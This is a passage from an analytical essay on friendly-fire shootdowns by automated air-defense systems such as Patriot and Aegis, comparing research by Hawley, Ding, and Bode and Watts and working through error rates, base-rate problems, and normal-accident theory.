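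The project is more persuasive where it criticizes the Army's own human-factors specialists. Hawley's team reviewed about 20 years of the specialists' Patriot assessments and found that they had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires. The specialists' methods had hardly changed as operators moved from manual control to supervision. When tests exposed human errors, officials often dismissed them as training problems to fix later, then rarely fixed them.

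The team's two main recommendations were that the Army should reconsider how it divides tasks between the computer and the operators, so that soldiers make the real decision to fire, and that it should develop more expert crews. A month later the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, and for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

### A larger command post

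The Army tried the first recommendation during a test of new Patriot software, for which soldiers trained from fall 2005 through summer 2006. It added a fire coordination center to the battalion command post, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If this worked, the center would take over engagement decisions from the existing battery and battalion stations. The Army had begun to doubt that two people in a van could manage an engagement, but it did not yet know whether a larger team would see the situation more clearly and decide quickly enough.

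The trial could settle neither point. The soldiers completed their scheduled training but did not reach the required level of performance, and test planners rewrote some events to work around their weaknesses. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Because the soldiers were poorly prepared, nobody could tell how far the new center, the software or the crews were responsible. Hawley calls such an exercise a "hollow test", a government auditors' term for one that meets the requirement to hold a test but adds little knowledge.

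The Vincennes incident had already given some reason for caution about the center. The ship had a full combat information center, and several people in it repeated the same false report. A larger team helps only if its members have different information or check each other's conclusions.

The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided. This gap was harder to fix than an equipment defect. When a test revealed an equipment defect, the program manager had to submit a repair plan, and an evaluator tracked its progress. For a training defect, the evaluator could only notify the responsible commands, which did not have to respond.

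By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Hawley reported, however, that courses were not much longer than before and that soldiers still left their posts before becoming proficient. In tests, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script. This 2017 account may not describe the crews of 2026.

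### Army and Navy practice

In a 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. They treat Aegis's Auto-Special setting as equivalent to Patriot's automatic mode, and Auto SM as equivalent to Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Drawing on doctrine, training material and accident reports, they argue that the two services used very similar automation in different ways.

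Army guidance from 2002 made automatic the default mode for Patriot, reversing the Army's original advice to crews. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, even when the computer could do so alone. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favored the system's decisions and the Navy favored people's, but add that neither approach prevented fatal mistakes.

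The contrast is only partial, because the Navy manual also tells crews that, if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy was teaching this rule three years after Vincennes, and similar reasoning contributed to the Tornado shootdown.

The Vincennes crew relied too little on Aegis's altitude readings and too much on a misleading IFF display. Kahn and colleagues present the incident as a case of bias against automation. They say Aegis identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognize this, but Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type.

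Gettysburg was also an Aegis ship, but its crew trusted the equipment too much, the same fault that Kahn and colleagues associate with the Army. A service's doctrine may therefore emphasize human judgment without ensuring that every crew questions what it sees on the screen.

The Navy changed Aegis after both accidents. Bode and Watts report that research after Vincennes led to a series of display changes. The Gettysburg investigation found a weakness in how ships trained together. The Navy has started training initiatives since then, but they are too recent to judge by accident records. Better displays can help a crew read a track correctly, but a cruiser's crew also needs practice with the carrier's staff to learn which aircraft are still returning.

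### Software and the people who use it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks that studies of crews start too late in the events that lead to an accident. In *Machine Failing*, he traces military accidents to the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which a contractor completes requirements, design, construction and testing in sequence. Operators usually try the product near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents because contractors build confusing displays, fail to discover how crews will actually use the system, and leave known faults in place when it is too late to redesign the system.

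Ding tests the argument by reconstructing four cases and comparing each with the predictions of Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory. Ding deliberately chose accidents that other researchers had used to illustrate those two theories. The best evidence for Ding's theory would be a known hazard that arose during development, did not make the system more complex and could not have been removed by better training.

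| Case | Evidence about software development | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An engineer had asked for a better altitude display | Gunfight, wrong IFF reply, unchecked reports |
| Patriot, 2003 | Known identification faults remained | Rote training, interacting false tracks |
| Destroyer John S. McCain, 2017 | Designers replaced physical controls with touch screens without consulting the Navy's human-factors experts | Tired crew, little training, use of a backup mode |
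| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Developers repaired planning software with users' help | Skilled team, one short operation |

Ding's best evidence comes from the Vincennes case. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at Aegis's main contractor in the mid-1970s, had served on ships with earlier combat systems during the Vietnam War. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending and recalls "literally screaming" at a manager about it. He also recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements and then came back for a single meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe asked for much the same feature Jaffe had wanted.

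That episode is hard to explain as an unforeseeable interaction, and training could not have added the missing indicator. But the account relies on the memory of someone who lost the argument, and the crew could have found the correct altitude on another console. Ding also cites a government audit that found Aegis crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of a test attack. The audit's interviews ended in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot have shaped this finding.

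For Patriot, Ding relies heavily on Hawley and accepts that the false tracks in the F/A-18 case fit Perrow's theory fairly well. But Ding doubts that more experience would have greatly reduced the risk, because operators had so little time and information, while Hawley considers expertise essential. Patriot officers reportedly spared the second F/A-18, which offers some support for Hawley's view, but they had more time than the crew that shot down the first.

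Hawley's account of the 2006 test also suggests that Ding's remedy, earlier feedback from operators, could improve the software and still leave crews unprepared to use it.

The destroyer McCain collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. In backup mode, the ship's steering system let crew at several stations take control, and they became confused about which station controlled each propeller. Sailors had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid accidental rudder changes. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred physical controls, which the Navy could have learned before installing the system.

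The Kabul case is Ding's only example of success. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed its flight-planning tool through repeated trials with users. When the evacuation of Afghanistan overloaded the tool, the developers made several repairs within 12 hours while liaison officers passed on what users needed. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the operation. A planning error could have left an aircraft without a refueling tanker, but the software did not choose targets or fire weapons.

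The comparison is weak because the Kabul software differed from the other three systems in its purpose and period as well as in how its developers worked. Ding also describes the waterfall method as typical of military software, so the method cannot by itself explain why some of these systems had accidents while many others did not. Ding reports that the US military is moving Aegis toward continuous software development, which could eventually allow a comparison of similar ships before and after the change.

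The findings on Gettysburg were published after Ding's article. They fit part of its argument, because the ship deployed with known faults in its network, but the contributing causes the U.S. Navy listed all involve people rather than software.

### A catalog of 28 systems

Bode and Watts looked beyond the United States and cataloged 28 systems that at least 60 countries have operated between them: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend wider areas and six designed mainly against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded its automated functions, its major upgrades and, where they could, its reaction time in automatic mode and the number of targets it can handle at once. Their sources were manufacturers' brochures, government statements, think-tank reports and the press.

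Several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's long-range S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in so little time. They call human control "meaningless" both because operators lack the time and understanding to make a real choice and because successive upgrades have left them with less to decide. They worry that governments have come to accept this minimal role without openly debating it, and will accept it in other weapons too.

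A formal requirement for human control may achieve little. American law, for example, has since 1987 required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defense system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement for human control.

Reaction time is a poor measure of the operator's role, however, because a faster computer can leave a person more time to think. In the earlier example of a sea-skimming missile traveling at 900 meters per second, cutting tracking and launch from ten seconds to six would give the operator 11 seconds to decide instead of seven. The six-second reaction time limits the operator only if the crew has already chosen automatic mode.

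Some upgrades also give operators better information. The manufacturer of the French Crotale system promotes an infrared camera that can help an operator distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are often secret and that crews may not use every automatic function, so their catalog is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews usually use them.

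Bode and Watts's accident studies give more detail about operators. In 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was operating without the battery's separate radar and command vehicles. In 2020 an Iranian crew using a Russian-made Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176. An Iranian commander said the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and could not reach their superiors to ask permission. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Bode and Watts think the crew probably fired in manual mode, because an airliner would not have matched the computer's criteria for a cruise missile.

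These crews belonged to organizations very different from the US Army, but they were nearly as isolated as the Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado. Poor training may also have contributed to the losses. Bode and Watts chose these cases because an aircraft was lost, so the cases cannot show how often isolated crews identify aircraft correctly.

### Do different organizations get different results?

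Hawley's study and three others agree that crews trusted Patriot too much, but these are not four independent findings, because the other three rely on Hawley's work for much of what they report about the system.

The Army and Navy records also leave the question open. Both services have shot down aircraft by mistake, as a structural theory would predict. The two Patriot shootdowns happened ten days apart and the two Aegis ones 36 years apart, but nobody has published how many opportunities for such a mistake each system had. The systems also differ, and Aegis crews are larger and write many of their own rules, so a difference in accident rates might come from the equipment, the training or the number of friendly aircraft nearby.

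There is better evidence that organizations influence how tightly coupled their systems are. The Army chose Patriot's default mode, how many people would supervise a battery and whether to deploy one without its data link. These choices change how much time, information and help the crew has, all part of what Perrow meant by structure. An organization can therefore lower its risk even if Perrow is right that structure matters most.

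High-reliability theory also has to be stated more narrowly than "good organizations have fewer accidents". Hawley cites aircraft carrier flight decks as examples of high reliability but says that Patriot units do not qualify. Gettysburg was escorting a carrier, yet its sailors did not give the captain enough forceful backup. Safe habits on a flight deck evidently do not spread automatically to the air defense team on another ship. The investigators found that people across the strike group could have prevented the shootdown, which counts against calling it unavoidable, although missed opportunities are easier to find afterwards.

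Patriot's foreign users could provide a fairer test. Bode and Watts list ten other countries with the system, including Germany, Israel, Japan and Saudi Arabia, and report that four other states had used it in combat by 2021. Their crews have similar equipment but different training and careers. None of the four studies compares their results, and small numbers would make this difficult. If one army's shots were wrong 18 percent of the time, as two of 11 were in Iraq, and another's 5 percent of the time, researchers would need about 90 engagements by each army to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also need to know how many friendly aircraft each army's crews had correctly left alone.

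## What tests and combat records say about error rates

Patriot's record in Iraq can look either poor or good, also partly because the number of friendly aircraft that crews left alone is missing. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries in 2003, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) during the war, according to the Defense Science Board, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

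### Four ways to count two shootdowns

Two events are too few to estimate any rate precisely. If wrongful shots occur independently, a count of two is reasonably consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 in a war of this size (the 95 percent interval).

| What the two shootdowns are divided by | Rate | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US Patriots | 18% | 2% to 52% | When a battery fires, how likely is the target to be friendly? |
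| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 | How dangerous is Patriot to an average friendly flight? |
| 2.5 million pairings of a sortie with a battery | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 | How rarely must a battery err to keep pilots safe? |
| 40 battery-months of US deployment | 1 in 20 months | 1 in 165 to 1 in 5.5 months | How long can a battery operate before it makes such a mistake? |

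The third row multiplies the sorties by about 60 American and allied batteries. Many of those pairings never happened, because an aircraft over northern Iraq was out of range of a battery in Kuwait. But one battery could observe the same aircraft many times, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations "in the millions". The board concluded that even very unlikely failures could produce a fratricide. The last row assumes that all 40 US batteries operated for the full 30 days.

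The share of engagements that are wrongful depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 percent, but friendly pilots would have been no safer. The rate per sortie is therefore a better measure of the danger to pilots. A commander deciding how far to trust the next recommendation to fire needs a figure closer to the one in the first row.

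The rate per sortie also has a weakness, because it averages flights with very different risks. Suppose 2 percent of the sorties, or 820, returned with a failed transponder, and only those flights could be shot down as the Tornado was. Their risk would have been one in 820, while the average over all flights was one in 41,000.

Analysts also disagree about what to count as an engagement. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* counted 12, three of them (25 percent) with friendly planes. The third was presumably the F-16 that a battery locked onto but never shot at, which would count in a study of how often the system picks the wrong target but not in a study of deaths.

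The Army's claim of a perfect record against missiles raises the same difficulty. Patriot destroyed all nine missiles it engaged, but Iraq fired at least 23, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Four of the other 14 were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army did not fully explain the remaining nine. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites Central Command as saying that batteries held fire on six missiles because of where they were going to land. Nine out of 23 is therefore too low a success rate for Patriot, since a crew has no reason to fire an interceptor at a missile falling into empty desert.

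Patriot shot down no Iraqi cruise missiles, which operators can confuse with aircraft. Stricter criteria for calling a track hostile might have saved the Tornado, but in another war they might let more attackers through. Judging whether a change improved the defense or only made it more cautious requires a record of both friendly aircraft shot down and attackers missed.

### Why a good classifier can give bad alerts

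Even a computer that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile will give many false alerts if nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose Patriot displayed a false missile track once in every 10,000 sorties and detected all nine of the real missiles it engaged. The expected number of false alerts is 41,000 / 10,000 = 4.1, and the share of alerts that are false is

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 31 percent.

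Nearly a third of the computer's warnings would be false, even though it would classify 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because the share of false warnings depends on how common real missiles are as well as on how accurate the computer is.

| False missile tracks per sortie | Share of alerts that are false, 9 real missiles | Share of alerts that are false, 900 real missiles |
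|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 4% |

Crews who had trained for a heavy missile attack had good reason to trust an alert under the conditions in the right-hand column, but the conditions in Iraq were those in the middle column. To keep false alerts below 5 percent of all alerts there, the computer would have had to produce no more than one false alert in about 86,000 sorties.

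A crew could hardly have learned this from its own experience. If each of the 13 alerts in the example appeared at only one of 60 batteries, about four batteries in five would have seen none. Someone with records from the whole theater would have had to work out the rate and tell the crews.

The real rate of false tracks was probably much higher than one in 10,000 sorties. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (Military.com, 2004) quotes Riggs's finding that "ghost" missile tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. CBS News cites an Army report that they appeared at batteries in various parts of the theater. If 200 of them appeared during the invasion, about 96 percent of missile tracks in that period would have been false.

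The rate of ghost tracks should also be calculated with a different denominator. Interference can create a track where no aircraft is flying, so the number of ghost tracks may depend more on how many radars operate close together than on how many sorties pilots fly.

With only two wrongful engagements among 200 false tracks, at least 99 percent of the false tracks ended without a launch. According to CBS News, the computers usually corrected the mistakes on their own, so this figure doesn't measure how well the operators caught errors. The operators' contribution can't be calculated because nobody has published how many false tracks lasted long enough to require a decision, or how many of those a person rejected.

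### Exercises before the war

Patriot crews had "shot down" friendly aircraft in exercises for years. CBS News quotes a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. The military later confirmed that Patriots with simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a battery would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real.

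Official counts are sparse. A spokesperson for Joint Forces Command, which ran joint training, told Boese that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" during an evaluation in March 2000. For April 2002, the spokesperson confirmed simulated engagements of friendly forces but gave no number. Neither statement includes the number of friendly flights, so these statements alone are not enough to calculate an error rate.

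The estimated error rate also depends on whether an analyst counts aircraft or decisions. If one mistaken identification covered the whole formation of four F-16s, the exercise produced one error and four losses. Treating the losses as four independent errors would make the estimated rate look more precise than it is.

The exercise rate was almost certainly higher than the wartime one, because a single exercise is very unlikely to have included 20,500 friendly flights for each mistaken engagement. Part of the reason may be that crews in an exercise know a mistake will kill nobody, and that planners try to make identification difficult. Stone's *All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team* describes a two-week evaluation over the Gulf of Mexico in September 1995, with Aegis cruisers, radar aircraft, F-15s, and helicopters on both sides. In 2003, by contrast, no Iraqi aircraft flew.

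These differences make exercises a poor guide to how many aircraft will be lost in a war, but a good way to discover how mistakes happen. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester from 1994 to 2001, traced some of the problems in early tests to incompatible equipment. According to Government Executive, he wrote in 1995 that services and weapons used different message formats, terminology and methods of matching tracks. An Army briefing after the invasion said that exercises in the region had also shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified.

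### Software tests after the war

Public reports give no count of the mistaken shots that Hawley's team saw when the Army tested its larger command post and new software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6). Reports on later tests are no more precise.

| Software and test dates | What testers disclosed about mistakes | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6, 2006–07 | Frequent fratricides; mixed performance against aircraft and cruise missiles | One battery at a time |
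| PDB-6.5, developmental test, 2008 | "Some incidents" of misclassified targets and wrongful engagements | No test of Mode 5 IFF |
| PDB-6.5, user test, 2009–10 | Better against some threats, worse against others | First test to link two simulated batteries |
| PDB-7, 2012–13 | Better against some threats, worse against others; details classified | Many experienced operators had left the unit |
| PDB-8, late 2010s | All five targets engaged; some shortfalls classified | Five targets |

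*Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the Pentagon testing office's assessment for 2007, reports that the Army had only one simulator of the necessary kind for the PDB-6 test. This seriously limited the test, which could not reproduce how two batteries reinforced each other's false reports before the F/A-18 shootdown. The office also still wanted the simulators upgraded to model IFF. If simulated aircraft cannot answer IFF queries properly, a crew may make more mistakes than it would in combat, or may learn to ignore a missing reply.

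In the 2008 test, engineers had to leave out Mode 5 because aviation authorities worried about its signals. *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the office's 2009 assessment, reports that Patriot engaged some targets it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have attacked.

The most consistent finding is that operators were inadequately trained. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* concluded after the 2009–10 test that the system's complexity had exceeded the operators' abilities and training. DOT&E's *Patriot* called training inadequate for complex engagements in the PDB-7 test and both earlier user tests, and DOT&E said the same of PDB-8. Four poor results in a row are stronger evidence of a lasting weakness than one would be, though each unit was also learning new software.

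Measuring the risk directly would require an enormous number of test flights. If a battery lets *n* independent friendly flights pass without a mistake, the upper limit on its true error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. A test with 500 flights and no errors therefore could not rule out a rate of 0.6 percent, or 246 wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties. Showing that the risk is below one in 20,500 would take about 61,500 error-free flights. A simulator could run that many, but it would reproduce only the failures its programmers had thought to include.

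The Army has also changed how crews use Patriot, so the 2003 rate may not apply to today's batteries. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a setting that requires operators' explicit consent before the system engages a track. Weapon Safe replaced the awkward practice of keeping launchers on standby. In 2017, Hawley reported that the Air Force still kept the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

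### Combat since 2023

Recent wars have added many engagements but few usable error rates. By December 2024, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times, and USS Gettysburg had fired on two friendly jets in one episode. If each attack had led to one engagement, that episode would imply an error rate of about 0.5 percent, with an interval from roughly 0.01 to 3 percent.

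That calculation substitutes attacks for engagements, but the two correspond poorly. One attack can involve several missiles, and fighters may destroy some of them before a ship has to fire. The German frigate Hessen's failed shots at an American drone count as mistakes in the Red Sea, but not as US Navy mistakes. The range for the Navy also overlaps slightly with Patriot's 2 to 52 percent, so these figures cannot establish that Aegis crews make fewer mistakes per engagement.

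The record from the Gulf is even harder to use. It remains unconfirmed whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, so it is unclear whether they belong in Patriot's count.

After large attacks, Ukraine's air force announces how many missiles and drones it has shot down. These tallies support claims about success, but they omit mistaken shots and the mode each battery was in. Records from the other wars have the same two gaps. The published findings on Gettysburg omit how many other engagements took place in each mode and how often crews examined a friendly track and held fire. Without those numbers, nobody can compare the error rates of automatic and semi-automatic fire.

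Early claims of success also need caution. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then reduced its claim to 24, according to the Los Angeles Times. Congressional investigators found strong evidence for far fewer interceptions. CBS News reported that some Patriots had fired at missiles that did not exist. Those shots hit nobody, so counts of fratricides do not include them.

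### What it would take to tell a normal accident from a defect

Perrow's theory and the simpler explanation, that the Army left an ordinary defect in place, both predict that wrongful shots will be rare. Two shots are too few to show which is right, and a later period without any would not settle it either. If the 2003 rate had not improved, the chance of losing no aircraft in another 41,000 sorties would still be about 14 percent.

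Even a proven fall in the accident rate would not show whether the defect explanation or Perrow's was correct. Repairing a defect should reduce accidents, but so should loosening the coupling, for instance by making operators consent to each shot, and the Army did some of both after 2003. Continued accidents would also fit either explanation, because the repair could have failed or new combinations of failures could have appeared.

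The explanations differ more clearly in the pattern of causes. An ordinary defect should produce the same mistake repeatedly until somebody fixes it. In a system prone to normal accidents, mistakes should cluster where several faults coincide, and new combinations should keep appearing after engineers fix the old ones. This invented example shows the number of wrongful recommendations to fire per 100,000 friendly tracks:

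| Condition | Ordinary IFF defect | Interaction of two faults |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | 1 |
| Silent transponder only | 60 | 5 |
| Missing data link only | 1 | 3 |
| Both faults | 60 | 60 |

In the middle column, the transponder accounts for nearly all the mistakes. In the right-hand column, the separate effects of the two faults would add up to only about seven, so most of the 60 come from the combination. An investigator who saw only accidents in which both faults were present could not tell the columns apart. Telling them apart requires the two middle rows, which consist mostly of cases that never become accidents.

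Even a large war might produce too few wrongful recommendations for this comparison. If 2 percent of transponders are silent and 5 percent of batteries lack a data link, about 2,500 of the 2.5 million pairings in Iraq would have involved both faults. At 60 mistakes per 100,000 pairings, one or two mistakes would be expected among them. Investigators would therefore also need to count brief mislabels that the computer later corrected, which are far more common. A larger count would be more reliable because random variation is about 70 percent of a count of two but only about 7 percent of a count of 200.

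Each battery or ship would need to record every such mislabel, along with the engagement mode, the launcher status, the condition of IFF and the data links, and who or what corrected the error. It would also need to log a sample of correctly labeled friendly tracks, so that analysts could see how often the same faults occurred without a mislabel. DOT&E has recommended collecting reliability data from Patriots in the field, but its proposal concerns the time between critical failures, which does not measure how often a working battery misidentifies aircraft.

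Investigators could find an interaction in these logs, but Perrow's theory also requires that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, which the logs could not establish. For that, investigators need hazard analyses and test reports written before the accident, especially the full reports on the 1997, 2000 and 2002 exercises. If those reports describe jets that Patriot misclassified as missiles because of broad criteria or missing IFF replies, the Tornado was shot down because of a known defect. If the exercise mistakes had unrelated causes, the case for a normal accident would be stronger.
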